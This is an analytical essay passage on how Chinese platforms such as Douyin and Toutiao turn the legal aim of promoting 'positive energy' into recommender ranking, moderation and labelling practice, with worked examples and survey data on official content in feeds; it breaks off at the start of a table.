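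Article 10's ban on harmful keywords in user profiles applies at about this point, but it may no longer suit the technology. Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) reports that Douyin now barely relies on manual tags for users or videos. If someone keeps watching clips that the authorities discourage, the user's list of numbers can move towards those clips without containing any keyword that an inspector could find or an engineer could delete.

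**Prediction.** A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each candidate. These include finishing the video, liking it, sharing it, following its creator and marking it as unwanted. Some actions come much later, such as returning to a saved video or searching for its subject. Douyin names a "Wide & Deep" model, whose wide part memorises which features have often occurred together and whose deep part generalises to rare or new combinations. Douyin updates the estimates within minutes of new behaviour.

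**Scoring.** Douyin's "recommendation priority formula" multiplies the predicted probability of an action by the value weight of that action. Since the model predicts many actions, the ranking score is the sum of these products:

ranking score = p₁ × w₁ + p₂ × w₂ + … + pₙ × wₙ

Each p is the probability that this user takes a particular action on this video, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. An unwelcome action, such as tapping "not interested", can have a negative weight.

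Outsiders had already seen this formula in 2021, when an employee worried about videos that could encourage self-harm gave the *New York Times* an internal TikTok document. Gizmodo identifies it as "TikTok Algo 101", and TikTok confirmed it was genuine. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the simplified formula added four products, one each for likes, comments, plays and expected playing time. TikTok could also lower the rank of categories the user had already watched that day, and it penalised videos that begged for likes. The document suggested that Douyin used a similar recommender.

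Douyin changed its ranking weights as its videos got longer. When most clips lasted 15 seconds, the recommender mainly predicted whether a viewer would finish a clip. Longer videos did badly on that measure even when people valued them, so Douyin moved to a mix of objectives.

**Re-ordering.** Ranking by score alone can fill a screen with near-copies of whatever the user likes most, so Douyin groups similar clips and spreads them out before display. Its demonstration also has a slider for random disturbance, which makes the list more varied as the visitor turns it up. YouTube has experimented with a similar rule that allows at most *n* closely similar items in every *m*. Some platforms handle variety within the ranking process rather than as a separate step, as Alibaba's live-shopping app Diantao describes in its notice *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*.

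**Manual intervention.** Staff can overrule the software, as Article 11 requires. Chen's summary of the interview lists manual rules, business decisions, safety review, content quality and "value orientation" among the factors that determine who sees a clip. Liu insists that the algorithm must be controllable, because otherwise Douyin could not have launched it.

### What Douyin left out

Douyin published the form of its formula but not the value weights. They appear neither in the press reports nor in Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, which summarizes the company's own article. An outsider can't tell whether a share counts twice or twenty times as much as a like.

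The formula also seems incomplete. According to the summary, Douyin's scores also take account of content characteristics, creators' earnings and "ecosystem health". None of these is a viewer action, so they must enter either as extra terms or through the way Douyin sets the weights. Positive energy would most likely enter as part of ecosystem health, but the summary does not explain how Douyin measures ecosystem health or whether it affects scores enough to change the order of a feed.

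It would also help to know who or what chooses the weights. Douyin's vice-president, Li Liang, said in January 2025 that the company's top metric is users' long-term retention (纯钧, Huanqiu, 2025). According to Thorburn and colleagues, some platforms use software to find the weights that most improve such a metric. If Douyin does the same, and staff raised a weight to promote positive energy, the software would tend to lower it again whenever it reduced retention, unless staff fixed its value by hand.

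The published accounts contain little about reserved places. One article on the Douyin site denies that the platform forces influencers on its users and credits their fame mainly to users' choices. That may well be true of influencers, but Article 11 requires Douyin to present mainstream content on first screens, and popularity alone cannot guarantee that any will appear there.

### Six entry points, with an invented example

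Suppose a platform predicts only three actions and weights finishing a video at 1, liking it at 2 and sharing it at 4. It has two candidates for first place in a user's feed. Video A shows a prank. Video B shows a real rescue, and the platform has labelled it positive. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented video | Finish (weight 1) | Like (weight 2) | Share (weight 4) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
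| A, a prank | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.84 |
| B, a real rescue | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.73 |

The prank ranks first, although the viewer is more likely to like the rescue. A finished video counts as 1, so the prank's lead of 0.11 is worth eleven finished viewings for every hundred times the platform fills that slot. A legal value could enter the ranking system at six points.

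| Where the rule enters | What happens to A and B | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on what the platform may recommend | A ban on pranks removes A, and B moves up | All viewers lose all pranks, including harmless ones |
| Bonus or penalty in the ranking score | A bonus of more than 0.11 for B, or a penalty of more than 0.11 for A, puts B first | 0.11 of predicted engagement here, and never more than the bonus when one clip overtakes another |
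| Changed value weight | B comes first if the weight of a like rises from 2 to more than 7.5 | The order of every feed can change, whatever the clips are about |
| Reserved slot | B takes the first place whatever it scores | 0.11 here, and more when good labelled clips are scarce |
| Variety rule in re-ordering | A drops below B if the viewer has just seen several pranks | Viewers who want more of the same have to wait for it |
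| Limit outside the ranking, such as a timer | A stays ahead of B, but the session ends sooner | Viewing time, including time spent on worthwhile clips |

Filters, reserved slots and variety rules are constraints that the feed must meet whatever the ranking scores are. A bonus or a changed weight only changes the scores, so a clip with enough appeal can still rank above one the rule favours.

Changing the weight is the clumsiest way to help the rescue. The viewer is only slightly more likely to like B than A (0.10 against 0.08), so the weight of a like has to rise almost fourfold before that difference outweighs A's lead in finishes. The higher weight also promotes other clips that viewers tend to like. A third invented clip, of a kitten, has probabilities of 0.40 for a finish, 0.12 for a like and 0.02 for a share. Under the original weights it scores 0.72 and comes last. If the platform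 raises the weight of a like to 8, the kitten comes first with 1.44, ahead of the rescue with 1.33 and the prank with 1.32.

People's Daily Online proposed adding replays, saves, in-depth comments, "knowledge density" and long-term value to the weight table. A platform can count replays and saves, but people also replay pranks, so a high count doesn't show that a video is valuable. Knowledge density is a property of the video itself, so it isn't recorded in data on taps and viewing times.

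The platform could raise the weight of a like only for clips it has labelled positive. In the example, a weight just above 3.1 would then put the rescue clip first. But this is a bonus that grows with the predicted likes, and it requires the same label as any other bonus.

Because candidate selection comes before ranking, a bonus in the ranking score can't help a clip that selection has left out. If few rescue clips reach the shortlist, even a very large bonus won't change the feed much. To fill a reserved slot reliably, a platform may need a separate supply of approved clips that bypasses the usual selection.

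Timers avoid these problems because they don't change the ranking. The same is true of the changes to default settings that People's Daily Online recommends, such as turning autoplay off unless the user asks for it. The commentaries argue that controlling defaults takes less effort than controlling content and is easier to verify. Both points seem right, but these measures don't change which videos the system recommends before the viewer stops watching.

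### When a bonus and a quota part ways

In the example, a bonus of 0.12 and a reserved first place produce the same feed, with the same loss in total original score. More generally, a bonus can reproduce the result of a quota as long as the candidates stay the same. For example, a quota might require three labelled clips on a screen with ten places, when only one would make the top ten without a bonus. As engineers raise the bonus, labelled clips overtake unlabelled ones one at a time until, barring ties, the screen contains exactly three. These are the three labelled clips with the highest original scores, which a sensible quota would also pick.

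In mathematics, this bonus is called a Lagrange multiplier. It is measured in the same units as the objective and set so that maximising the total score meets the constraint without enforcing it separately. A platform ordered to show three such clips in ten can therefore use either a fixed constraint or a bonus, and a user looking at the screen that day could not tell which it had chosen.

The bonus and the reserved slot produce different results when the supply of labelled clips changes. Suppose that one day the best labelled clip scores only 0.40. The bonus raises it to 0.52, so the prank stays first at 0.84. The platform loses nothing, but the feed has no positive clip in first place. The reserved slot puts the weak clip first anyway, and the platform loses 0.44, four times the usual loss.

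On a day with many labelled clips, the platform might have ten that score 0.80 each, along with ten pranks like A. The bonus lifts every labelled clip to 0.92, so they fill the first ten places. A single reserved slot moves only one labelled clip to the top, and pranks fill the other nine places. Counting scores before the bonus, the total for the ten places falls by 0.40 with the bonus and by 0.04 with the slot.

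A bonus limits how much engagement the platform gives up for each clip it moves up, but the amount of positive content can vary. A quota guarantees a minimum amount of positive content, however much engagement the platform loses. A company worried about losing viewers therefore has reason to prefer a bonus, while a regulator has reason to prefer a quota, because nobody can detect a bonus without access to the system. People's Daily Online also leans toward quotas, asking for stable places for mainstream content in the feed and for shares that the public can check and trace.

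Engineers could also adjust the bonus every day to keep the share of labelled clips constant. The bonus would then work as a quota and, like any quota, would promote weaker clips on days when few good labelled ones were available.

The effect of a fixed bonus varies between viewers as much as it does between days. A bonus of 0.12 lifts the rescue above the prank for someone for whom the prank leads by 0.11, but not for a fan of pranks for whom it leads by 0.30. The bonus therefore mostly reaches people who were already nearly willing to watch the rescue. If the rule is meant to reach everyone, including people who would rather not watch, the platform needs a reserved slot or something equally blunt.

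Viewer feedback makes the two methods differ more. Suppose viewers often swipe past the rescue and its predicted chance of being finished falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Its score drops to 0.68, or 0.80 with the bonus, and the prank returns to first place. Because Douyin updates its predictions within minutes, a bonus that was large enough to put the rescue first in the morning might be too small by the afternoon, while the reserved slot would still show the rescue.

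### Who decides what is positive?

A timer needs only a clock and, if it applies to children, a way to tell whether the user is a child. Every other route needs a person or a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) to recognise the content that the rule is meant to favour. The prediction model cannot do this, because a staged rescue and a real one get the same ranking score if users are equally likely to finish, like and share them. Douyin describes its algorithm as finding correlations between behaviour and features of content, "rather than understanding the content itself". Cognitive Technology Team gives the example of a sunset, where the software can estimate how long people will watch without modelling why they find it appealing.

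Engineers can change the general value weights without labelling any clips. But if they give more weight to likes or saves, they are using those actions as a proxy for positive energy, which they cannot measure directly. Users then decide which clips rise, and they may prefer clips that have nothing to do with positive energy. A variety rule also needs no labels, only a measure of how similar two clips are. It will space out rescues just as it spaces out pranks, unless someone exempts the approved kind.

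Labels also introduce errors. Classifiers usually produce a probability, and platforms can multiply a bonus or penalty by it. If the bonus is 0.20 but the classifier gives the rescue only a 50% chance of being positive, the clip gains 0.10 and stays just behind the prank. A clumsily filmed rescue might lose its place to a polished fake that the classifier scores higher.

Diantao's safety checks, like Youku's, pass doubtful cases to people. Douyin gets nearly 100 million new videos a day, so even with human review, software still does much of the work. If a classifier were wrong about one video in a hundred, it would mislabel almost a million a day. Douyin reviews popular clips more often, which focuses human attention on what most viewers see, but also means that a clip may reach much of its audience before anyone has looked at it closely.

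The minors' mode on Douyin gives an idea of how much people can label. In July 2026 the company announced that a multimodal language model, which processes text, images and sound, now screens videos for children. Human experts then choose good ones with "positive values", and a second model assigns an age range, as Ifeng Tech (2026) reports in *抖音优化适龄推荐算法*. In *抖音宣布优化适龄推荐算法*, Yang Liang (2026) of the news site DoNews adds that the age range depends partly on a video's values and how hard it is to understand. The pool holds 7.7 million videos and grows by about 6,000 a day, or roughly six for every 100,000 uploaded to Douyin. Most uploads may be unsuitable for children, so this figure does not measure how many videos the experts could review at most. Still, labelling the main feed to the same standard would take a far larger staff or much more trust in the model.

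Liu says the first step in policing content is to define it, because reviewers and models both need a clear standard to learn from. The law supplies much of that standard for illegal content, but a company that wants to reward "positive energy" has to write its own. The people who label the training examples then decide the difficult cases, such as whether a nurse's post complaining about unpaid overtime should get a ranking bonus, a penalty or neither.

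## How did platforms turn "positive energy" into engineering?

ByteDance faced such questions years before the Provisions existed. Around New Year 2018, the Beijing office of the internet regulator accused its news app, Toutiao, of spreading "pornographic and vulgar information" and halted updates to several sections for 24 hours. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, the company removed or suspended the accounts of more than 1,100 bloggers. It also replaced the app's "Society" section with one called "New Era", a slogan of Xi's. The new section relied heavily on state media coverage of government decisions. Shen (2018) reported in TechNode that Toutiao was hiring 2,000 reviewers and preferred Party members.

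Toutiao, which had 192 million monthly users at the time, promised a white paper on how it vets content (Sixth Tone, *Chinese News Aggregator Promises More Transparent Management*). Its senior engineer, Cao Huanhuan, also explained the recommender to engineers from other companies, telling them that staff constantly design, monitor and manage the models. According to *Tik Tok Algorithm*, an English version of the talk by leehanchung (2020), the company can easily count clicks, reading time, likes, comments and reposts. It has no direct measure of how well it suppresses vulgar content and clickbait, limits advertisements and promotes important news, but Cao said a large recommender needs these goals too.

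### The apology of April 2018

None of this satisfied the authorities. On 29 March 2018 the state broadcaster, China Central Television, criticised advertisements on Toutiao. On 4 April the media regulator announced "rectification measures" for Toutiao and Kuaishou. Six days later it ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app with 17 million users, according to Caixin's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

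ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, posted an apology at about four the next morning. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, published the Chinese text and translated most of it. Zhang wrote that the product "took the wrong path" and that content had appeared that did not fit the socialist core values. He said the company had put too much emphasis on technology without recognising that technology must be guided by those values and must spread positive energy.

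The China Media Project reads the letter as a *jiantao*, a political self-criticism addressed to those in power. That makes it good evidence of what the authorities wanted to hear, though not of what Zhang believed. His account of the company is also hard to reconcile with Cao's talk three months earlier, which already included promoting important news and suppressing vulgar content among the recommender's goals.

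The first set of remedies came under the heading "Introducing correct values into technology and products". Zhang promised to:

- strengthen the Party's work inside the company and teach all staff about core values, the guidance of public opinion and the law;
- make social responsibility part of how the company assesses its business units;
- work more closely with "authoritative" (official) media and distribute more of their content;
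- give the editor-in-chief more responsibility, correct the defects of algorithms and machine review, and increase the review staff from 6,000 to 10,000.

Fan (2018), in *Why China Cracked Down on the Social-Media Giant Bytedance*, adds a blacklist of banned users and better screening technology.

Despite the heading, only the promise about official media clearly requires the recommender to favour any content, and Zhang did not say how much more official media content users would see. Most of the other promises concern staff and screening. In the statement that Caixin quotes, Zhang blames a filtering system that had fallen behind, so the company could not ensure it distributed "only positive information", which treats making a feed positive as a matter of removing everything else.

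### What ByteDance did next

Zhang permanently closed Neihan Duanzi. On the day of the apology, Douyin temporarily removed its live streams and comments for what it called a complete system upgrade. The China Project's *Bytedance* describes that phrase as a common euphemism for censorship.

The review staff grew beyond the promised number. Emilie Xie, Qiguang Yang and Sun Yu interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in Chinese news and technology between September 2019 and August 2020 for a report published by the Columbia Journalism Review. The latest figure they received for ByteDance was 15,000 "censors". The expansion had begun before the apology, with Toutiao's hiring drive in January 2018, though the shutdown of an app presumably sped it up.

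It is harder to show that official media gained distribution because of the letter. One interviewee said that news about Xi "has always been at the top" of Toutiao. If so, the most visible form of promotion began before the letter.

ByteDance had commercial reasons to go slowly. In 2017 venture investors asked Zhang why so much of Toutiao consisted of social ills, celebrity gossip and crude jokes. As some of them later told Meng and Dai, in *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology*, Zhang answered that viewership fell sharply in every internal test of subjects such as international affairs, science and technology. A manager at another news app told the Columbia researchers that staff rarely intervene by hand because "the data will fall" when they do. Both accounts are anonymous and neither gives a figure, but both report a drop and come from people with access to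 the numbers.

### Slots, sections and official accounts

In the apps that the Columbia Journalism Review report covers, editors usually filled the top of the page and the algorithm filled the rest. The manager who disliked manual intervention made one exception, for "the articles that need to show on top". The editor-in-chief of a personalised news app said the work had two steps, raising the click-through rate and then following "the basic principles of correct values", which the chief editors applied by intervening.

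The CAC helped decide what platforms did. Staff at several apps described notices that listed sensitive words, stories to play down during important events and items the apps must not recommend. These notices often came without warning and could change at any time. But they were easier for engineers to implement than a phrase like "positive energy", because software can match a word or block a story without having to interpret it.

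Douyin also gave positive-energy videos a separate section of the app, according to *#PositiveEnergy Douyin* (Chen, Kaye and Zeng, 2021). A separate section is easy for the platform to add because it leaves the main feed unchanged, but people who don't want such videos need not open it.

Shared lists reach those people more easily. When the researcher Jeffrey Ding opened a Douyin account in 2019, the first thing he saw was a video of an anti-riot drill by the Chinese army's Hong Kong garrison. According to the South China Morning Post, the clip had 88 million likes and was listed as the most searched item. ByteDance told the newspaper that accounts gain followers through the quality of their content and users' preferences. Hong Kong was in the news and the clip had many likes, so it may have reached the top without staff promoting it, but one new account is too little evidence to tell.

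Official bodies learned to make content that suits a feed. By about 2020, government bodies had almost 83,000 accounts on Toutiao and more than 17,000 on Douyin, according to the Columbia Journalism Review report. State media recruited young specialists to replace what the South China Morning Post calls "bureaucratic droning". The platforms helped them with technology and expertise, and in some cases built the system behind a state outlet's own app. There is better evidence for this kind of help than for formal training courses for official accounts.

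Publishers also negotiate with platforms for better placement. All the news publishers in the Columbia study had staff who prepared content for particular platforms and managed relations with them. A manager at a traditional outlet said its staff talk to the platforms' editors, who may then move its content to a better position. Promotion arranged this way would not show up in the ranking code.

### From a value to a label

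Software cannot act on a term as broad as "positive energy", so platforms usually put it into practice in four stages. First, someone writes a definition that different reviewers would apply in much the same way. Reviewers then use it to label many examples, and the platform trains a model to imitate their decisions. Finally, the platform decides what happens to an item when the model's confidence is high enough.

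Cao's talk gives the most detailed figures on how well this worked at Toutiao. The figures cover content that the company wanted to remove or restrict.

| What the model looks for | Training examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Tens of millions of images | 99% | Not stated |
| Vulgar content | More than a million texts and images | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Abuse | More than a million | Over 95% | Over 80% |

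Recall is the share of bad items that the model catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Suppose users post 1,000 vulgar items and the model has 90% recall and 80% precision. It catches 900 of the vulgar items and misses 100. It also flags 225 harmless ones, which brings the total flagged to 1,125.

Toutiao accepted those false alarms. Cao said that recall mattered more and that the company could even sacrifice some accuracy for it. This is sensible when a person checks the flagged items, and at Toutiao, if the risk model flagged an ordinary user's post, the post went to a second round of review. An item that drew many comments, reports or negative reactions went back for another check.

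The same balance would be wrong for a ranking bonus. A false alarm would give extra viewers to an undeserving clip, and no creator would complain. A platform that rewards positive content therefore needs higher precision than one that screens out vulgar content, although positive content is a vaguer category. Even in 2018, Toutiao had trouble with the vaguer categories. Its models for fake news, clickbait and misleading descriptions reached a recall of about 95% only when reviewers checked their output.

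#### Stand-ins for the positive

One way to avoid judging the content is to label its source. Staff at news apps told the Columbia researchers that they mark articles from Party media and large traditional outlets to give them priority. A list of approved outlets is short and easy to maintain and apply. Under this system, a Party newspaper's report on a hospital gets priority over the nurse's own clip about unpaid overtime there, whether or not the report is more accurate.

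Douyin instead publicly describes "quality" in terms of how viewers respond. In Huo Minhan's *让“出彩”者“出圈”* (2026), an article on algorithms and popular art in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Douyin manager Lu Yao names four traits of good content: viewers gain something from it, it offers a fresh experience, it expresses things in the creator's own way, and it moves people and gets them to interact. None of these traits refers to the Party's values, so a bitter, well-made film about a hospital could have all four, as could a video of a firefighter's rescue.

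Lu illustrates Douyin's move to a wider mix of objectives with a 450-minute video explaining the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Few people finish it in one go, but it does well on shares, follows, saves and return visits, so the recommender gives it more weight than its immediate popularity would justify. It has had more than 360 million views.

Zhang Yiwu, a professor of Chinese at Peking University, writes in the same newspaper that algorithms do not naturally understand artistic depth, so their designers use replays, saves and the depth of comments as proxies for depth, rarity and cultural value. The long video shows that such proxies can promote worthwhile work that would rank low on completion rate. They are less useful for identifying positive energy, because creators can stage a touching scene to collect the same signals.

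### How Douyin describes its own method

The fullest recent account is Chen Yuli's November 2026 interview, almost four hours long, with a member of Douyin's operations team under the pseudonym Liu Xiao. It gives the company's version of events, and Chen introduces it by asking how much of Douyin's work on content is real and how much is systematic self-justification.

Liu describes four steps: define, identify, act and communicate. Defining means writing down which content Douyin should block or avoid distributing too widely. Reviewers and models identify this content together. Douyin trains separate models for online abuse and for rumours, and specialist editors handle finance, medicine and international affairs because ordinary reviewers lack the expertise.

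The third step, acting, ranges from limiting a clip's reach to measures against the whole account. Because review gets stricter as the audience grows, a clip that is acceptable with a thousand viewers may be unacceptable with a million. This makes sense if the worry is the effect on the public, but it means Douyin's definition depends on audience size as well as the video's content.

Communicating means telling creators the rules. Douyin has a public code of conduct, which Liu admits is too long for anyone to learn by heart, so the company tells users which rule they have broken each time. It also runs an account called Douyin Safety Centre. *Douyin's playful platform governance* (Ye, Huang and Krijnen, 2025) examines this account alongside the platform's policy documents. The paper describes how Chinese platforms use such accounts to present their regulatory side through fictional people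 or animated figures, and calls Douyin's approach "playful governance". Creators who know the rules can censor themselves before they upload, which saves the platform a lot of reviewing.

#### Snakes, and kneeling to one's elders

Liu cites videos of snakes and insects as examples of content that breaks no law but may offend. Many people dislike them, but some are good popular science. Douyin uses reports and taps on "not interested" to stop the unpleasant ones from spreading too widely, and takes down the worst.

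The other example is closer to a dispute about values. In parts of Shandong province, dozens of relatives kneel before the family's elders at New Year. Commenters argue over videos of the custom, with some calling it a relic of the empire and others accusing these critics of disrespecting tradition. Douyin uses surveys and data on users' behavior to check whether they dislike such clips, and recommends fewer if they do.

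Douyin thus decides a question about values by measuring how much the clips annoy viewers. Engineers can work with that measure, and the company doesn't have to decide whether kneeling is a virtue. But the clips could easily count as positive energy because they show respect for elders, and Douyin would still demote them if a survey found them unpopular.

#### Promoting the official version

Douyin promotes some content about controversial news as well as removing some. It published trial rules for such news in May 2025 after discussions with the authorities, experts and the media. A dedicated team decides what is problematic about a story, models screen for false claims and extreme opinions, and operations staff then give wider circulation to authoritative media reports of the facts and to "rational" views. Deciding which views are rational is a judgement about content, and in this case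 Liu says openly that staff use that judgement to promote some items over others.

Douyin's rules also discourage people at the centre of a scandal from cashing in on it straight away. Legal scholars objected that no law forbids this. Liu replies that many who rush to profit earn little and end up disgraced, while the platform gets the blame. The rules therefore go further than the law requires, in the name of a healthier atmosphere.

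Chen concludes that value orientation, manual rules and business decisions help to shape a video's reach. This is a useful admission, because platforms have often defended their feeds as neutral reflections of what users like. But the conclusion is too general to show how much each factor matters, since it would be true whether value orientation decided one recommendation in ten or one in a million.

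Liu also argues that governing content doesn't cost Douyin money, because bad content destroys trust and drives people away, and the company wants users who stay for years. Liu says that hostile comments make up a tiny share of all comments, and that their share of the comments people see is almost ten times smaller, but gives no absolute figures for either.

Liu and Zhang Yiming could both be right, even though Liu's claim seems to contradict what Zhang told investors in 2017. Zhang was describing how many people watched during a test, and Liu is talking about whether they come back over the long run. A dull but worthy clip might lose viewers today without reducing how many return over a year, or it might drive them away for good. Chen writes that being able to control an algorithm is entirely different from being willing to pay for doing so.

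### Millions of jurors

Douyin also leaves some of the judging to its users. In March 2025, the Caixin journalist Guan Cong flagged a video as possibly false and came across an invitation to become a "community reviewer". Joining required an identity check and a multiple-choice test on the platform's policies, according to *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (Guan, 2025). The dashboard listed 5.96 million reviewers.

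Each day Guan received 20 short videos and voted on whether Douyin should recommend them to others, then saw a red and blue chart of the other jurors' votes. Douyin takes the votes into account when it decides whether to deny exposure to a video. If every juror used the full quota, they would cast about 119 million votes a day, little more than one for each new video, so juries can cover only a small part of what people upload.

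Most of the clips were borderline, such as copies of popular sketches, scenes from daily life and spliced film excerpts, and Guan often could not tell why Douyin had selected them. Jurors were quick to reject advertisements, crude material and alarming claims. Many seemed to be judging whether Douyin should delete the video, which was not the question on the screen.

They did much worse with facts. Of the 140 videos Guan reviewed in the first week, about half were too ambiguous to judge, and many made claims that an ordinary user could hardly check.

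| Claim in the video | How the jurors voted | Outcome, where Guan gives one |
|---|---|---|
| In 1420 the emperor Zhu Di had 3,000 palace maids skinned alive | 75% against recommending | Not given |
| North Korean artillery hit eight US and South Korean tanks | 41% in favour | Fit to recommend |
| A SpaceX test failed because Indian engineers had taken over the company | 64% in favour | Fit to recommend |
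| A town government failed to put up a promised fence along a river | 65% in favour | Not given |

The jurors rejected the claim about the palace maids because it was gruesome and unsupported. They did not know whether it was true, so the vote was less of a success than it looks. Guan could not find out either. A professor of Chinese history did not know how an ordinary person could check it and suggested, without much hope, the official history of the Ming dynasty.

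Douyin passed the tank video although most jurors had opposed it. The company still makes the decision, and the jurors' vote is one input. Jurors have no way of knowing whether the video could pass with less than half the votes or whether something else outweighed the vote.

Jurors applied their own standard to stories about public problems. They approved unverified claims about a supermarket fire and a car-sales fraud because such videos "raised awareness" or helped people to defend their rights. A propaganda official would probably have preferred them to reject these videos. One juror did object to the video about the fence and suggested relying on government statements or professional reporting, which again amounts to labelling by source.

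The juries give Douyin a rough label for what a few thousand or a few million strangers find acceptable. They don't measure positive energy, and Douyin doesn't ask them to. Guan calls the scheme an "illusion of participatory content governance". That is a little harsh, given that the jurors filtered out a lot of crude material, but it fits their record on facts.

### Weibo, Kuaishou and the state's own apps

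Weibo has put more of its "positive energy" engineering into its hot list, which ranks hashtags by an index of search volume. Researchers can track how long each hashtag stays on the list and how it moves, whereas a personalised feed offers no comparable public record. *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (2023) uses such data to study how topics compete and how the platform intervenes.

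Official critics also doubt that hot lists simply reflect users' interest. *“流量权力”不得任性* (Zhejiang Propaganda, 2026), a commentary from the province's propaganda account, attributes a topic's popularity partly to users, but also to steering by the platform and to people who manipulate the rules. It mentions police cases against paid posters and a notorious price of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a place on a list. Where places are for sale, a platform that reserves some for official topics gives up income as well as clicks.

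Kuaishou came under the same order as Toutiao in April 2018. In September 2025, the regulator penalized it and Weibo over their trending lists (Luo and Li, 2025, *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*). Both companies had left popular gossip on the lists. Editors can intervene there more easily than anywhere else, so the failure can hardly have been technical.

An editor at one state media app told Columbia Journalism Review researchers that its algorithm puts "more weight" on public welfare and responsibility than a commercial one does. An editor at another said that they do not need to earn advertising money, and that no professional media organisation in China could match Toutiao or Tencent. State outlets had thus already tried something like the ranking that officials now want from Douyin, with public money to cover the loss of viewers, and most viewers had gone elsewhere. The weights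 may not be the only cause, since Toutiao's head start and its data explain part of the gap.

### How much of this reaches the ranking?

The evidence is good for some parts of a platform and thin for the ranking itself.

| What platforms did | Where it acts | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired reviewers and trained models to catch unwanted content | Moderation | The companies, with some figures |
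| Pinned official news and opened special sections | Editorial slots | Staff and outside researchers; users can see the results |
| Gave priority to articles from Party media | Probably the ranking score or a slot | Anonymous staff at news apps |
| Spread official reports more widely in a controversy | Not stated | A Douyin employee under a pseudonym |
| Distributed "quality" content separately | Candidate selection or ranking | A Douyin manager |
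| Promised to put correct values into technology | Public statement | Zhang Yiming |

The most direct evidence of a value in the ranking score is a set of notes on Toutiao's design by tianpan, from January 2018. Among the goals that are hard to measure, tianpan lists "highly-weighting important news" and giving low weight to content from low-level accounts. The notes also list pinning, which reserves a slot for an article, as an alternative to the high weight, so Toutiao may have used either or both. They don't include the size of the weight or who decided which news was important.

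Lu's "separate distribution" for quality content could mean a supply of good clips that bypasses the usual selection, a reserved share of the feed or a different set of weights. Douyin adopted it alongside help for little-known creators and a model for minority interests. It serves an approved theme, the "new popular arts", meaning work by amateurs who publish online. The national five-year plan took up this theme in 2026, and in August Douyin and Tsinghua University issued a joint report on how algorithms promote these arts. Lu presents all of this as support for quality, which might include support for positive energy but is easier to defend to users.

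Values can also shape a feed without being part of the ranking formula. Cao said Toutiao did not use a single number to decide whether to launch a new version of its recommender. The company had tried for years to merge its measures into one, without success, so a committee from several departments decided. Such a committee can reject a model that gains clicks by spreading vulgar content, which keeps the feed less vulgar than it would otherwise be, even if the ranking score does not account for vulgarity.

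An inspector would have to read the committee's minutes to find that out. People's Daily Online complains that platforms keep such trade-offs secret, and wants them disclosed much as food makers list ingredients and calories. It also says that some companies examine technical security closely in their self-assessments but give little attention to values. If so, even the confidential reports to the CAC may not show how much a platform's ranking favours positive energy.

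## Do feeds show more official and "positive" content?

Outsiders cannot see a platform's ranking formula, so researchers count what the platform shows users. They have mostly counted videos by source, because platforms verify official accounts and show who runs them. Regime-affiliated accounts are those run by government bodies, the Communist Party or state media outlets. "Positive energy" content is harder to count, because someone has to judge each video or at least its title.

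In spring 2020, official accounts supplied more of the videos on Douyin's trending page than any other kind of account. That was two years before the Provisions took effect in March 2022, and the trending page is a hot list rather than a personalised feed. There is less evidence about personalised feeds, and none of the studies below compares the same feed before and after the Provisions took effect.

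### Douyin's trending page in 2020

The Douyin figures come from *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (Lu and Pan, 2022). Lu and Pan recorded Douyin's 50 trending topics every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and later collected the 50,813 videos attached to them. They left Covid-19 out of the main analysis because official accounts posted so much about it that spring, but including it does not change the results.

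Regime-affiliated accounts posted 42.5% of the trending videos, ordinary users 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-official media 12.0%. Party committees own and supervise most Chinese newspapers and broadcasters, so the regime-affiliated category includes evening papers and local television stations as well as ministries. Multiplying the paper's count of each type of account by its average number of trending videos shows that media outlets posted about 87% of the regime-affiliated videos. Government and Party offices posted only about 13%, or between 5% and 6% of all trending videos.

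Some of those outlets were competing for the same viewers as everyone else. One topic on the list was about photos people had sent to the actress Jia Ling, and tapping it played a clip from *Hubei Daily*, an official provincial newspaper. The clip counts towards the official share, even though the CAC later punished platforms for filling their hot lists with this kind of celebrity news.

The 42.5% is also a share of videos, which may differ from the share of viewing. A clip at the bottom of a topic counts as much as the one that plays first, and a topic that trended for an hour as much as one that trended all day.

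#### How much of it was positive?

Four coders sorted the topics by title. They classified a topic as propaganda if it was about the Chinese regime, including routine announcements, or if it denigrated foreign countries or other outgroups. They classified stories about role models, morality and happiness as "positive energy" if they had nothing to do with the regime.

| Subject | Share of official accounts' trending videos | Example of a topic in this category |
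|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, broadly defined | 33.7% | Temporary traffic controls in Beijing |
| Human interest | 30.0% | The biggest full moon of the year |
| Breaking news | 14.0% | A forest fire that killed 19 local firefighters |
| Entertainment | 10.4% | A new song by Jay Chou |
| Positive energy | 8.1% | A delivery rider who saved six people who had fainted |
| Business | 3.8% | Tencent overtaking Alibaba in market value |

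On these figures, about 14% of all trending videos were propaganda from official accounts and about 3% were positive energy from official accounts. The 3% figure is probably too low by the Party's own standards. If the person who saved the six had been an official, the coders would have classified the story as propaganda, although officials would surely call it positive energy too.

In 2020, an official source was a poor indicator of positive content. More than half of official accounts' content on the trending page was news, curiosities and entertainment that any outlet might have posted. Platforms that favour approved sources, as some news apps did, will therefore promote much material that has little to do with the values in Article 6.

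### What official accounts post

The simplest way for official accounts to reach more viewers is to post more videos. In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 5.14 million videos that 18,684 regime-affiliated accounts posted on Douyin between 1 June 2020 and 1 June 2021. Police and other security bodies ran 6,099 of these accounts, state media 4,510 and propaganda departments 2,144. Fire brigades, drug rehabilitation centres and tourism offices also had accounts.

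| Level of government | Accounts | Videos in the year | Videos per account |
|---|---|---|---|
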